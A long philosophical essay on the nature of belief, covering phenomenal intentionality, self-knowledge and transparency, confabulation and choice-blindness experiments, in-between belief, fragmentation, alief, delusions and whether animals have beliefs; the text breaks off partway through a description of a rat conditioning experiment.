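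Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether the rules of grammar that speakers unconsciously follow count as mental. That is a fair defence of linguistics. But few people would say that a speaker *believes* these rules, and one reason may be that she can't bring them to mind. A version of Searle's principle restricted to beliefs is therefore more plausible than the original, though his argument gives it no special support.

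### Can experience fix what a belief is about?

Searle's argument is an early defence of what philosophers now call the phenomenal intentionality theory. On this theory, some mental states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them, and all other states get their contents at least partly from these. It rivals the causal and teleosemantic accounts of content, which start from links with the environment rather than from experience.

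Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave the best-known argument for it in 2002. They ask us to consider phenomenal duplicates, creatures that have exactly the same experiences throughout their lives.

1. Sensory experiences are already about things. Someone who sees a red pen experiences the red as belonging to an object, at a certain place in a room.
2. Phenomenal duplicates therefore perceive things as being the same way.
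3. There is also something it is like to accept what one perceives as true, so duplicates share their perceptual beliefs.
4. Thoughts about other matters have an experience of their own, such as what it is like to wonder whether to cook meatloaf. Together with the perceptual beliefs, these experiences settle many of the duplicates' other beliefs.

Suppose a woman is lying on a beach sipping a frappé, while a computer gives a brain in a vat exactly the stimulation her brain receives. On this view, the brain also believes that it is lying on a beach with a frappé, and is wrong. Many people find this natural, but a causal theorist may not, because the brain has never had anything to do with beaches. Robert Wilson objects that such intuitions depend on the theory one already holds. Likewise, if Swampman has Davidson's experiences, Horgan and Tienson can credit him with many beliefs immediately.

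The fourth step is the most disputed because it requires thinking to involve an experience beyond words, images and bodily feelings. Horgan and Tienson offer the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. Readers can hear the same words in their heads each time, but the two readings seem to feel different. A sceptic will say that the difference lies in the accompanying images, perhaps of a long drive in one case and a house guest in the other. Mendelovici tried to rule this out with figures of a thousand and a million sides, both of which look like circles when we picture them. Someone who mistakenly calls the thousand-sided figure a "megagon", the name for the million-sided one, could have the same image and word in mind as someone who uses the name correctly, while thinking of a different shape. Any difference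 in their experience would then have to come from the thought itself, but the example doesn't establish that there is a difference.

Wilson reports trying the experiment on himself. He thought that George Bush was president, and had images of a televised speech. After a short break he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive. His report counts against the claim that each content has exactly one feeling, but not against the weaker claim that several different experiences can give a thought the same content. A more serious problem is that philosophers who carefully examine their own thinking report different things, and there is no agreed way to tell who is right.

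Supporters also argue that only experience can make content precise. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a causal link to one seems to be a link to the other. Yet we seem to think about rabbits, and supporters say that this feels different from thinking about undetached rabbit parts. If they also say that no physical fact distinguishes the two thoughts, they must accept that experience is something beyond the physical facts. Pautz, who is sympathetic to the theory, objects to the argument partly for this reason.

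### Unconscious beliefs and unconscious believers

Even if experience fixes the content of conscious thoughts, the sleeping driver isn't having any. Galen Strawson accepts the consequence that "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state", but only to be disposed to enter one. Searle would say that the disposition itself has content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the disagreement may be partly about words, since both sides agree that the sleeper has the same disposition.

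Unconscious beliefs that conflict with conscious ones are harder to explain. Christopher Peacocke describes someone who consciously thinks that the sexes are equal but treats women as inferior. We would naturally say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs. On Cohen's account he doesn't, because he isn't disposed to feel it true that women are inferior. Cohen could say that the man has a bad habit rather than a sexist belief, but this sounds too generous.

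Uriah Kriegel's theory fits this case better. He holds that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe to it. The interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the facts, including everyone's experiences, except the unconscious contents she is working out. She could attribute sexist beliefs to Peacocke's man because of how he behaves. Kriegel thinks this still bases all content on consciousness, because the interpreter's ascriptions are conscious thoughts. But the consciousness is hers and not the man's, and how things seem to him is only part of the evidence. The theory gives much the same answers about his unconscious beliefs as interpretationism does.

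The hardest case for a conviction theory is a creature with no experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who becomes a tax lawyer and who, like Schwitzgebel's alien, seems from his behaviour to have beliefs much like ours. If we then learned that Rudolfo had never experienced anything, a conviction theorist would have to say that he never believed his clients' tax returns were due in April, even though he filed them on time.

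The phenomenal intentionality theory is less strict. Its supporters usually apply it only to mental states that actually exist, and allow that some merely possible creature might have states that are about things without being conscious. So the theory could be true of us without settling whether Rudolfo has beliefs. His case is a considerable problem for the conviction theorist. She can say that Rudolfo only registers the date and uses it, but we would still explain his behaviour by what he takes to be true. She needs a reason to think that a missing feeling deprives him of beliefs and not just of feelings.

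### Looking at the bridge to learn about oneself

People usually seem to know what they believe without observing their own behavior. Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that they do this by considering the world rather than by looking inward. If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I attend to the same things as I would if he asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency because I look through the question about my belief to the question about the world.

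It is puzzling that this works. Bridges close all the time without the driver having any opinion about them, so the fact that a bridge is closed is very poor evidence that she believes it is. Alex Byrne nevertheless thinks that she makes an inference from one to the other, following this rule:

If P, believe that you believe that P.

A person can follow Byrne's rule, "If P, believe that you believe P", only if she takes P to be true. Her conclusion that she believes P is therefore correct even if P is false. If a hoax email has convinced her that an open bridge is closed, she will still correctly conclude that she believes it is closed. The rule doesn't work for other people's beliefs, since I can't conclude from the state of the bridge that my neighbour has heard about it. Byrne can therefore explain why each of us has a special way of knowing our own beliefs without supposing that we have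 an inner sense that detects them. His account requires that an inference can give knowledge even though its premise isn't evidence for its conclusion, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

Richard Moran explains transparency differently in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He thinks that a person can answer a question about her belief by considering the facts because what she believes is up to her, in that she settles it by weighing reasons. When she says what she believes, she is committing herself and not just reporting a discovery. Moran contrasts this with a patient in therapy who correctly infers from her own behaviour that she blames a dead parent for abandoning her, although thinking about the parent gives her no reason to conclude that she was abandoned. She knows her attitude in the way her therapist does. Moran's account describes the difference between the patient and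 the driver very well, but it is less convincing for beliefs that nobody reasons about, such as a person's belief about her own name.

Transparency can also mislead someone about what she believed before she was asked. If she has just worked out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, she can truly say that she believes it, but she may be wrong to add that she believed it all along. She is reporting what she believes after thinking about the question, and sometimes the thinking produces the belief.

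### "It's closed, but I don't believe it"

G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s that some sentences are absurd to assert even though they could be true. Suppose the driver says, "The bridge is closed, but I don't believe that it is." The bridge could be closed without her believing it, and her colleague could say this about her without sounding odd. Moore's paradox is the problem of explaining why it is absurd for her to say it herself.

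Part of the answer is that someone who asserts a thing presents herself as believing it. But it would be just as odd for her to think the sentence silently, and that needs a different explanation:

1. Suppose she believes that the bridge is closed and that she doesn't believe it is closed.
2. Then she believes that the bridge is closed.
3. So the second half of what she believes is false.

She can't believe the whole sentence and be right. Transparency also explains why she is never tempted to believe it. To find out whether she believes that the bridge is closed, she considers whether it is closed, and she has just said that it is. If people found out about their beliefs by inspecting an inner store, we might expect someone to look there occasionally, find nothing about the bridge, and sincerely say that the bridge is closed but they don't believe it, which Moore thought was absurd.

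"The bridge is closed, but I believe that it's open" differs slightly, since it would be true if the bridge were closed and she had contradictory beliefs. Moran's patient could sensibly say something similar: "My father didn't abandon me, but it seems I believe he did." We can understand her because she has learned about one of her beliefs from evidence about herself, while answering the question about her father in the normal way.

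### Four identical pairs of stockings

Philosophers' examples make self-knowledge look easy. The experiments that psychologists cite against it mostly ask people to explain themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, set up what looked like a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked directly whether it had made a difference, nearly everyone said no, often with a worried look. (Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect by accident, in research where they had been trying to influence people with the smell of the clothes.)

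In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various things. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when asked to explain an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

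Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer why they respond as they do from general ideas about what usually causes what, rather than observing it, and are right when those ideas happen to fit. The best evidence comes from a study in which 152 students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in some cases with certain descriptions removed. Removing a description of a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted much the same. The first group apparently knew no more about the description's effect on them than people who had only guessed.

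The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. Others may have been right that something else mattered more to them.

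More importantly for a theory of belief, the shoppers' mistake about what led them to choose doesn't show that they were wrong about which pair they thought was best. Perhaps the last pair felt softer to them because it came last. A shopper who said "I think these are the softest" would then have reported her belief correctly without knowing what caused it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) develops this reply, arguing that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection with reasoning or looking back. I think the distinction between a belief and its cause is decisive in the stockings case.

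### Defending the wrong face

In a study that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, 120 people each looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then gave them the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked for their reasons. Three times, he used a card trick to hand over the face they had rejected. People noticed the switch at the time in about 13 per cent of these trials. The figure was no more than 26 per cent even when it included those who later said they had suspected something. Some people defended their supposed choice by mentioning features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

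Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness, and later found it in opinions too. In 2012 they and a colleague asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. When participants turned the page, a patch of glue on the back of the clipboard removed two statements and revealed their opposites beside the original ratings. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

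The team did something similar with political questions during Sweden's 2010 election campaign, altering people's answers to favour the rival coalition. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and 92 per cent accepted the altered overall score as their own. Afterwards, 48 per cent were open to voting for the other side.

These results are harder to dismiss than those of the stockings experiment, since the participants were talking about what they thought and not only about why. But they had an answer sheet in their own handwriting in front of them, which is normally excellent evidence of what someone said a minute ago. Some may have forgotten their first answer, and others may have changed their minds while defending the new one. Neither is a mistake about a present belief. Many may also have had no settled opinion, in which case there was little for introspection to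 find. The experiments do show that people can take an opinion from a sheet of paper and argue for it without noticing that it isn't the one they gave.

### Do we read our own minds as we read other people's?

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a picture shown on the patient's left reaches only the right half, while in most patients the left half controls speech. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right. Asked to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a shovel with his left hand and a chicken with his right. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled speech had not received the picture of the snow, and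 he had invented a sensible reason for choosing the shovel.

Peter Carruthers puts more weight on a similar case, in which the instruction "Walk" reached only a patient's right hemisphere. The patient got up and, when asked what he was doing, said he was going to get a Coke. He was stating what he intended to do, not explaining a past choice, and it seemed to him that he simply knew it.

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers concludes that we know our own beliefs, judgements and intentions by interpretation. He thinks people have a single mental system for understanding minds, which can use only what reaches it through the senses, including mental images and the sound of one's own inner speech. When the driver says silently to herself that the bridge is closed, she hears a sentence and takes it to express a judgement, much as she would if her colleague had said it aloud. She does this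 so quickly that it feels direct. She has more evidence about herself than about him, because she can't hear his inner speech, but the evidence is of the same general kind.

Someone could accept the split-brain cases and still say that people usually know their attitudes directly, and interpret themselves only when that fails. Carruthers replies that the patients can't tell when they are interpreting, so the feeling of direct knowledge is no evidence that we ever have it. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but not to conclude that direct knowledge never occurs. Amputees can feel pain in a missing foot, but it doesn't follow that nobody feels pain in a real one. And as he spoke, the split-brain patient may have formed the intention to get a Coke, which would make his report true.

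Carruthers's opponents can also use transparency as an alternative to the inner eye that he attacks. On Byrne's account, the driver moves straight from the fact that the bridge is closed to the conclusion that she believes it's closed, without interpreting any inner sentence. Carruthers can answer that "I believe it's closed" often just expresses her view of the bridge, and that she still has to interpret the remark to know that she has that view. No experiment described here decides between the two accounts, since both predict that she will give the right answer.

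These accounts give her different kinds of authority. For Carruthers, she is the best-informed observer, and someone who knew her well could sometimes be right about her judgement when she was wrong. For Byrne, she has a method that nobody else can use on her, and it rarely fails to identify what she now takes to be true. Moran adds that she is entitled to settle the question as well as to answer it. But none of them gives her special authority over why she believes something, or over whether she will act on it. If someone asked the forgetful driver at the wheel whether the bridge is closed, he would say at once that it is and that he believes it. His answer would be sincere and, by then, true, but it wouldn't show what he believed a moment earlier as he drove towards the river.

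## What does a person believe when words, feelings and actions disagree?

What people say, what seems true to them and what they do usually agree, and then it hardly matters which of these makes something a belief. When they disagree, as they do for the forgetful driver, the four criteria can lead to different conclusions about what the same person believes.

### Four hard cases

Schwitzgebel's paper on the forgetful driver also describes Juliet, an invented philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence. She is convinced that the races are equally intelligent and argues for this sincerely. Yet when she looks around a new class, the Black students never look bright to her. A clever comment surprises her more if a Black student makes it, and her bias affects her grading. She may know this about herself and be trying to change.

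If a belief is what seems true on reflection, Juliet believes in equality. A representationalist will probably say that she has stored this belief along with a contrary one that guides her reactions. Her conviction plays only part of the functional role of a belief, because it controls what she argues but not what she expects of her students. An interpreter who assumes that she believes in equality can predict her well in a debate, but not when she is marking essays.

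Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. In Schwitzgebel's description, she can criticise a friend over lunch for his daughter's drug use and sincerely deny that Adam has any such problem. But she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. What seems true to her depends on when we ask. Her suspicion presumably comes from something she has stored about Adam's smoking, and she may have stored the denial too. An interpreter could say that she believes he smokes and badly wants it not to be true. This explains much of what she does and feels, but it wrongly makes her denials look like lies.

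Geraldine is quite sure of one thing at lunch and of the opposite at two in the morning. Saying that she is 60 per cent confident doesn't capture this, because someone who was 60 per cent sure who would win an election would hedge whenever the subject came up.

The driver, Ben, is the easiest case for a representationalist, who can say that Ben stored what he read in the email and failed to retrieve it. If belief is a disposition to feel convinced when one considers the matter, Ben also believes that the bridge is closed. But the stored information isn't guiding his driving, so it isn't playing one of the main causal roles of a belief. On the interpretation view, the answer depends on the period we are predicting. We will best predict his route for the next ten minutes by assuming that he thinks the bridge is open, but over the whole month we will do better by assuming that he knows about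 the closure and sometimes forgets.

The last case, Capgras delusion, is a real disorder in which people say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. Some go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing person. A man who does this with his wife seems to feel convinced, and he must have some representation of her as an impostor to keep saying that she is one. But that representation does only part of what a belief would do. He is also hard to interpret, because believing that she is an impostor would explain why he keeps telling his doctors so, but not why he isn't looking for his wife.

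| Person and possible belief | Functional role | Stored representation | Best interpretation | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet: the races are equally intelligent | Partly filled | Yes, probably with a contrary one | Yes in debates, no in class | Yes |
| Geraldine: Adam smokes marijuana | Filled in some situations only | Probably, perhaps with a contrary one | Leans towards yes | Changes with her mood |
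| Ben, at the wheel: the bridge is closed | Partly filled | Yes, but not retrieved | No for this journey, yes for the month | Yes, once he considers it |
| Capgras patient: his wife is an impostor | Partly filled | Yes, but perhaps not as a belief | Unclear | Usually yes |

Some of these verdicts are open to dispute, particularly under "stored representation", where nobody has looked inside the person.

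### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel thinks none of the four determinately believes or determinately fails to believe. If believing consists in having a broad set of dispositions, some people will have only part of the set. He compares them to a woman who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. We could call her honest or dishonest for a particular purpose, but a careful answer would describe where she is honest and where she isn't. Similarly, if someone asks whether Juliet believes what she says, "yes" is a good answer for predicting which side she will take in a debate, and "no" is a fair one for a Black student deciding whether to take her class.

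We could know everything about Geraldine and still have no simple answer about what she believes. Schwitzgebel also argues that his opponents should accept such cases, because a state can partly fill a functional role and a person's behaviour can partly match a pattern. Even a representationalist normally requires a stored representation to be available for reasoning and action, and it can be available for some purposes and not others.

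Darrell Rowbottom suggests instead that beliefs shift with the situation, so that Juliet believes in equality at the debate and stops believing in it when she faces her class. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither. She could also undervalue a Black student's essay on racial equality even as she agrees with its conclusion. David Hunter holds that we can have beliefs we reject, which suggests that Juliet really believes in inequality. That fits her behaviour in class, but she is also reasoning and acting when she rejects the idea, and it seems arbitrary to count only the behaviour that suggests she believes it.

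Schwitzgebel's account describes these people accurately, but it explains little. He says that once we have set out Geraldine's dispositions, "There are no further facts to report" about what she believes, though we can still ask why she has them. For Ben, that question seems to be the important one. He has forgotten something he learned, which is why seeing the bridge reminds him of it. If we just call all three in-between believers, we leave out that Ben has had a lapse of memory, Juliet has a prejudice and Geraldine is avoiding a painful thought.

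### Nassau Street

In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis explains how he could hold his inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway. (In his own account the street ran roughly east–west and the railway roughly north–south, though some later accounts swap the two.) His beliefs were in overlapping fragments, which came into action in different situations:

1. One fragment contained the belief that the street ran east–west and the belief that the street and railway were parallel.
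2. Another contained the belief that the railway ran north–south and, again, the belief that the two were parallel.
3. Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment also contains whatever follows from it. If so, the first implied that the railway ran east–west, and the second that the street ran north–south.
4. No fragment contained all three original beliefs, so he never believed the contradiction that they add up to.

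When he finally put the fragments together, he changed his mind and decided that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

Lewis says that a person's beliefs may be separated into fragments by how they are stored or by how they are used, so one can accept fragments without being a representationalist. Schwarz argues in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* that separate storage wouldn't be enough for fragmentation on an interpretationist view, because the best explanation of the person's actions must attribute a belief to him in some contexts but not in others.

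Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, defend the version about storage. They think the mind keeps information in separate fragments, checks for contradictions only within a fragment, and usually updates one fragment at a time. It may also store the same belief in several fragments. On this view, Juliet can keep her belief in equality apart from contrary beliefs that become active in her classroom.

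Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence includes experiments on conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food, and then learns in another room that it doesn't. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. Psychologists have found this effect many times, in people as well as dogs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the lesson in the second room left the fragment of belief formed in the first room unchanged.

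They give a similar explanation of why people's scores on tests of implicit bias soon rise again after experimenters lower them. If the mind stores the bias in many places, an experimenter may have changed only one copy. *Implicit Bias and the Unconscious* describes the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists often use to measure this bias. People sort words or pictures by pressing one of two keys. Someone with a bias against Black people should be slower and make more mistakes when "African American" and "Good" are on the same side of the screen.

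This would explain the recovery, but a brief exercise might also distract people from a single stored association without changing it. The dog's behaviour shows that what it learned depends on the room, but it may have learned only one thing, that the bell means food in this room and not in that one. It is also not obvious that an association between a bell and food is a belief. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that readers who dislike their broad use of "belief" can replace it with "information". This sensibly keeps the psychology separate from a dispute about words, but a theory of storage doesn't answer the question about Juliet, which was which of her stored information counts as what she believes.

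*Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If beliefs are dispositions, calling Juliet's beliefs fragmented only restates the conflict in her behaviour. If beliefs are stored representations, the conflict arises because she can access some of them in one situation but not in another, and calling them fragmented adds nothing to that explanation. The second part of the dilemma might not trouble Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who see no important difference between two stores that a person can use only one at a time and one store of which she can reach only half. They also admit that they have no idea how to tell a badly organised store from a poor way of searching it.

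In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel accepts that a biased person may have contradictory representations but denies that they have contradictory beliefs. He argues that to explain what it means for someone to believe both things, we have to say when they act on each, which already describes their dispositions. This is a fair point about description, but a successful theory of fragments would also predict which changes of surroundings will alter a person's answers, which the description can't do.

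### Alief

Tamar Gendler thinks only one side of the conflict is a belief. In 2008 she introduced the word "alief" for an automatic, habitual response that can go against what a person believes. In one of her examples, visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, but some of them tremble. Their alief combines seeing the drop, feeling afraid and wanting to back away, and knowing about the engineering doesn't remove it. On this view, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs.

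Gendler's main argument is that beliefs change in response to evidence, while aliefs change in response to habit. Juliet came to believe in equality by reading the research, but the research hasn't changed how her students look to her. Aaron Zimmerman, who defends a similar view, points out that we wouldn't call an absent-minded person like Ben ignorant or try to change his mind by argument, as we would if he really believed the bridge was open.

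Schwitzgebel replies that the contrast is too sharp. If he starts parking somewhere new, he may immediately walk the right way from his office without thinking about it, so an automatic response can follow evidence quickly. Considered opinions can also ignore evidence. Juliet's belief in equality is tied to her politics, and she might be slow to give it up if research contradicted it. He also cites a 2009 study in which implicit bias fell sharply among people who had seen a lot of Barack Obama's presidential campaign, but that example is weak because a much larger study published the following year found hardly any change. The parking example is better because it shows that automatic responses aren't unresponsive to evidence by definition, though it leaves open whether they usually are.

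Others agree that Juliet's reactions need a separate category but don't accept Gendler's. *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, a post on a philosophy blog, treats implicit attitudes as states that represent the world but aren't beliefs, because they don't affect behaviour in the systematic way beliefs do. Another post, *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, considers the idea that both states are beliefs, a conscious one that guides planned actions and an unconscious one that guides unreflective behaviour. It calls this picture comforting because we tend to identify with our conscious attitudes.

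Alief fits the walkway case well, because the visitor's fear doesn't lead her to any conclusions about the glass. It fits Juliet's case less well, because she makes judgements about people, such as that one applicant seems less able than another, and acts on them in ways that take intelligence. It fits Geraldine's even less well, because in some moods she says outright that Adam smokes. Ben takes his old route out of habit, but he is planning his day as if the bridge were open when he asks his spouse to fetch the dry cleaning.

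### Delusions

The dispute about delusions is partly about whether they behave like beliefs. Gregory Currie argues that some of them are really imaginings. We can imagine things without evidence, without making them fit what else we know and without acting on them, and a deluded person seems to treat his delusion the same way. On this view, he mistakes something he imagines for something he believes. But people can usually stop imagining something when they want to, and they don't defend what they imagine when their doctors challenge it. Andy Egan has therefore proposed a state midway between imagining and believing, which he calls "bimagination". *Delusions, Levels of Belief, and Non-doxastic Acceptances* (2011) suggests that the patient accepts the delusion without believing it. A lawyer can accept that his client is innocent in a similar way, although the lawyer, unlike the patient, knows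 that he is doing so.

Lisa Bortolotti argues in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2010) that delusions are beliefs. Her main argument is that the faults that supposedly disqualify delusions are common in ordinary beliefs. People without any disorder also ignore evidence, contradict themselves and fail to act on what they say. If we still call their opinions beliefs, we need some other reason not to call the Capgras patient's delusion a belief. Murphy agrees in *The Folk Epistemology of Delusions* (2012) that her opponents set too strict a standard. He suggests that we may call something a delusion when we take it to be a belief but can't explain it in any everyday way.

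Many patients do act on their delusions. Simon Wessely and colleagues reported in 1993 that roughly half of 83 deluded patients recently admitted to hospital had done something that fitted a delusion, though seldom anything violent. The figure may be too high for deluded people in general, because those who act on their delusions are more likely to end up in hospital. It also covers many kinds of delusion, and it is hard to find a comparison for it because nobody knows how often people act on their ordinary beliefs.

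Delusions trouble philosophers when the patient doesn't act on them. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Mad Belief?*, mentions patients who say that the nurses are poisoning them but happily eat the food, and a man who says he is to be married that evening but makes no preparations. Some failures to act are compatible with belief. A Capgras patient may be afraid of the impostor, or may have learned that the police won't listen. Either reason could excuse him, as the bomb excused Joe from offering his beer. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie have argued that dispositionalism can count delusions as beliefs. *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* (2011) replies that it can do so only if who believes what depends largely on everyday standards for believers, and that deluded people don't meet those standards.

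Schwitzgebel finds Bortolotti's comparison with ordinary irrationality convincing but thinks that many delusions may still be in-between cases. He imagines Daiyu, who has a state that is supposed to be the belief that most pearls are white. Watching a sunset caused it, and its main effect is that she says "seventeen" when asked for a number. She would say that most pearls are black. Nobody would say that she believes most pearls are white, although Lewis might have to if the same state plays the role of that belief in most people. We can then imagine a long series of people, each slightly more normal than the last, ending with an ordinary believer. If belief begins at no clear point in the series, some people in it will be in between. This makes room for in-between delusions, but Schwitzgebel admits that it doesn't show whether any actual patient has one.

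For *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (2017), Rose, Machery and colleagues asked more than 5,500 people in 22 countries about a story in which a man named Don says, after a car accident, that an impostor has replaced his wife. In one version, he refuses to eat with her or sleep in the same bed, and 91 per cent of people said he believed she was an impostor. In the other, he carries on living with her as before, and 80 per cent still said he believed it. Rose and colleagues conclude that people disregard a person's other behaviour once he sincerely asserts something.

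"Disregard" is too strong, since the share of participants who denied that Don had the belief rose from 9 to 20 per cent. Participants also had to choose between "believes" and "does not believe", so they could not say that he was somewhere in between. Still, if most had been unsure, we would expect the answers to divide more evenly. The study is good evidence against the claim that ordinary people stop attributing belief when words and actions conflict. It is weaker evidence about what Don believes, unless everyday usage determines what he believes.

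### Should a theory force an answer?

Bortolotti objects to the idea of in-between belief on practical grounds. If we can't say whether a patient believes his delusion, it is hard to say whether he acted intentionally, and doctors and courts need to know. Schwitzgebel replies that these questions really are hard in many cases, so a theory that made them easy would mislead us.

*The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* gives a practical argument against the view that sincere agreement is enough for belief. It argues that we should use the word "belief" for what matters most, which is how someone generally acts and reacts. Juliet would then have to look at how she treats her students before crediting herself with believing in equality. A parent who says his children's happiness matters more than their grades would have to ask whether he lives that way.

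One can agree that people should examine themselves and still think that this has no bearing on what they believe. For example, we could tell Juliet that she believes in equality and should be ashamed of her grading. The disagreement comes from different views of what a theory of belief is for. Schwitzgebel says that there are only better and worse ways of conceptualising the world, given the facts and our values, so he treats a good practical reason to use the word "belief" in a certain way as a reason to accept the corresponding theory. Someone who thinks that "belief" names a kind of state for psychologists to discover will want to know what is in Juliet's head, even if it would be useful to describe her differently.

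A theory that gives no answer should still explain what has gone wrong, which is easier in some cases than in others. Ben's case is simple enough that "he knows, but he forgot" leaves little to argue about. For Geraldine and the Capgras patient, a narrower question is often better. If a Capgras patient hits his wife, a court can ask who he thought she was at that moment and what he thought she was about to do. Those questions may have clear answers even if the question of what he has believed since he fell ill does not.

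## Do animals and infants without language have beliefs?

Juliet and Geraldine can at least tell us what they think, but we have to judge what a dog thinks by what it does. In 1972 Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't notice, and stands barking with its paws against the oak. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would almost certainly be right.

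In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson asks what exactly a dog believes when we say it believes that a cat went up an oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, but Davidson sees no way to draw this distinction for the dog. Even if we say only that the dog believes, *of* that tree, that the cat is up it, Davidson answers that the dog must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, he argues, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn, and we have no idea how to find out whether it has them.

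According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have replied that a dog may understand trees quite richly through their smells and their use in marking territory. People can also have beliefs about things they barely understand. For example, someone who never studied chemistry can believe that boron is an element.

### Fido's bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, finds strong arguments both for and against animal belief. In his example supporting it, a dog named Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone and later digs at that spot. A belief and a desire explain this just as they explain why a man goes to the fridge for the beer he saw his wife put there. Dogs and humans are related and behave alike in many ways, so Stich thinks it would be remarkable if this kind of explanation were correct only for humans.

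But Fido doesn't seem to have the concept of a bone. He knows nothing about what bones do in a body, he would take no interest in a blue whale's collarbone, and a well-flavoured plastic bone would fool him. If a person were this ignorant about bones and couldn't be taught, we wouldn't say they had beliefs about them.

David Armstrong hoped that animal psychologists would discover what dogs' concepts are. Stich imagines that they succeed, and can list every shape, texture and chemical that makes a dog, Fido, react as he does to bones. Stich argues that it would still be wrong to say Fido believes there is a bone in front of him, and even worse to say he believes there is an object with certain organic molecules on its surface, because we can state what someone believes about a subject only if they share many of our own beliefs about it. Davidson holds a similar view, but requires the believer's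 other beliefs about the subject to be mostly true rather than mostly like ours.

Fido therefore has states with the causes and effects of beliefs but without content we can put into words. Stich thinks the everyday concept of belief doesn't settle whether such states are beliefs. He answers the question in his title by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

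Stich concludes too quickly that a belief has no clear truth value if we can't state its content. If someone has moved the bone, Fido is wrong about where it is, and we can see this without knowing how he thinks of bones. This is easier to understand on Robert Stalnaker's account, which takes the content of a belief to be the set of possible situations in which the belief would be true. The state of Malcolm's dog rules out situations in which the cat is up the maple, whatever words we use for the trees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the account has trouble with mathematics, because all mathematical truths are true in every possible situation and so seem to have the same content. This is a serious objection to the account as a theory of human belief, but it hardly matters for dogs.

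### Rats that stop pressing

Stich's case that Fido has beliefs rests on how naturally we explain the dog's behavior by beliefs and desires. Davidson accepts that we often have no better way to explain what animals do, but denies that this shows they have beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might say that a missile followed its path because it wanted to destroy the plane, and they would be wrong. A functionalist therefore needs a way to tell when an animal's action really comes from a belief.

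Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that an animal's action shows belief and desire if it depends on what the animal has learned about the action's outcome and on how much the animal now wants that outcome. Behaviour that looks purposeful can fail this test. In a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl moved away from chicks at twice the speed at which they ran towards it, and came towards them at twice the speed at which they ran away. A chick could get the food only by retreating from it, but the chicks went on chasing the bowl. Their running didn't seem to depend on anything they had learned about where it would get them.

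Rats do better. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Dickinson published an experiment with this design:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind, which came whether or not they pressed.
2. The experimenters took the lever away and gave the rats injections that made them ill after eating one of the foods. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food.
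3. The experimenters put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

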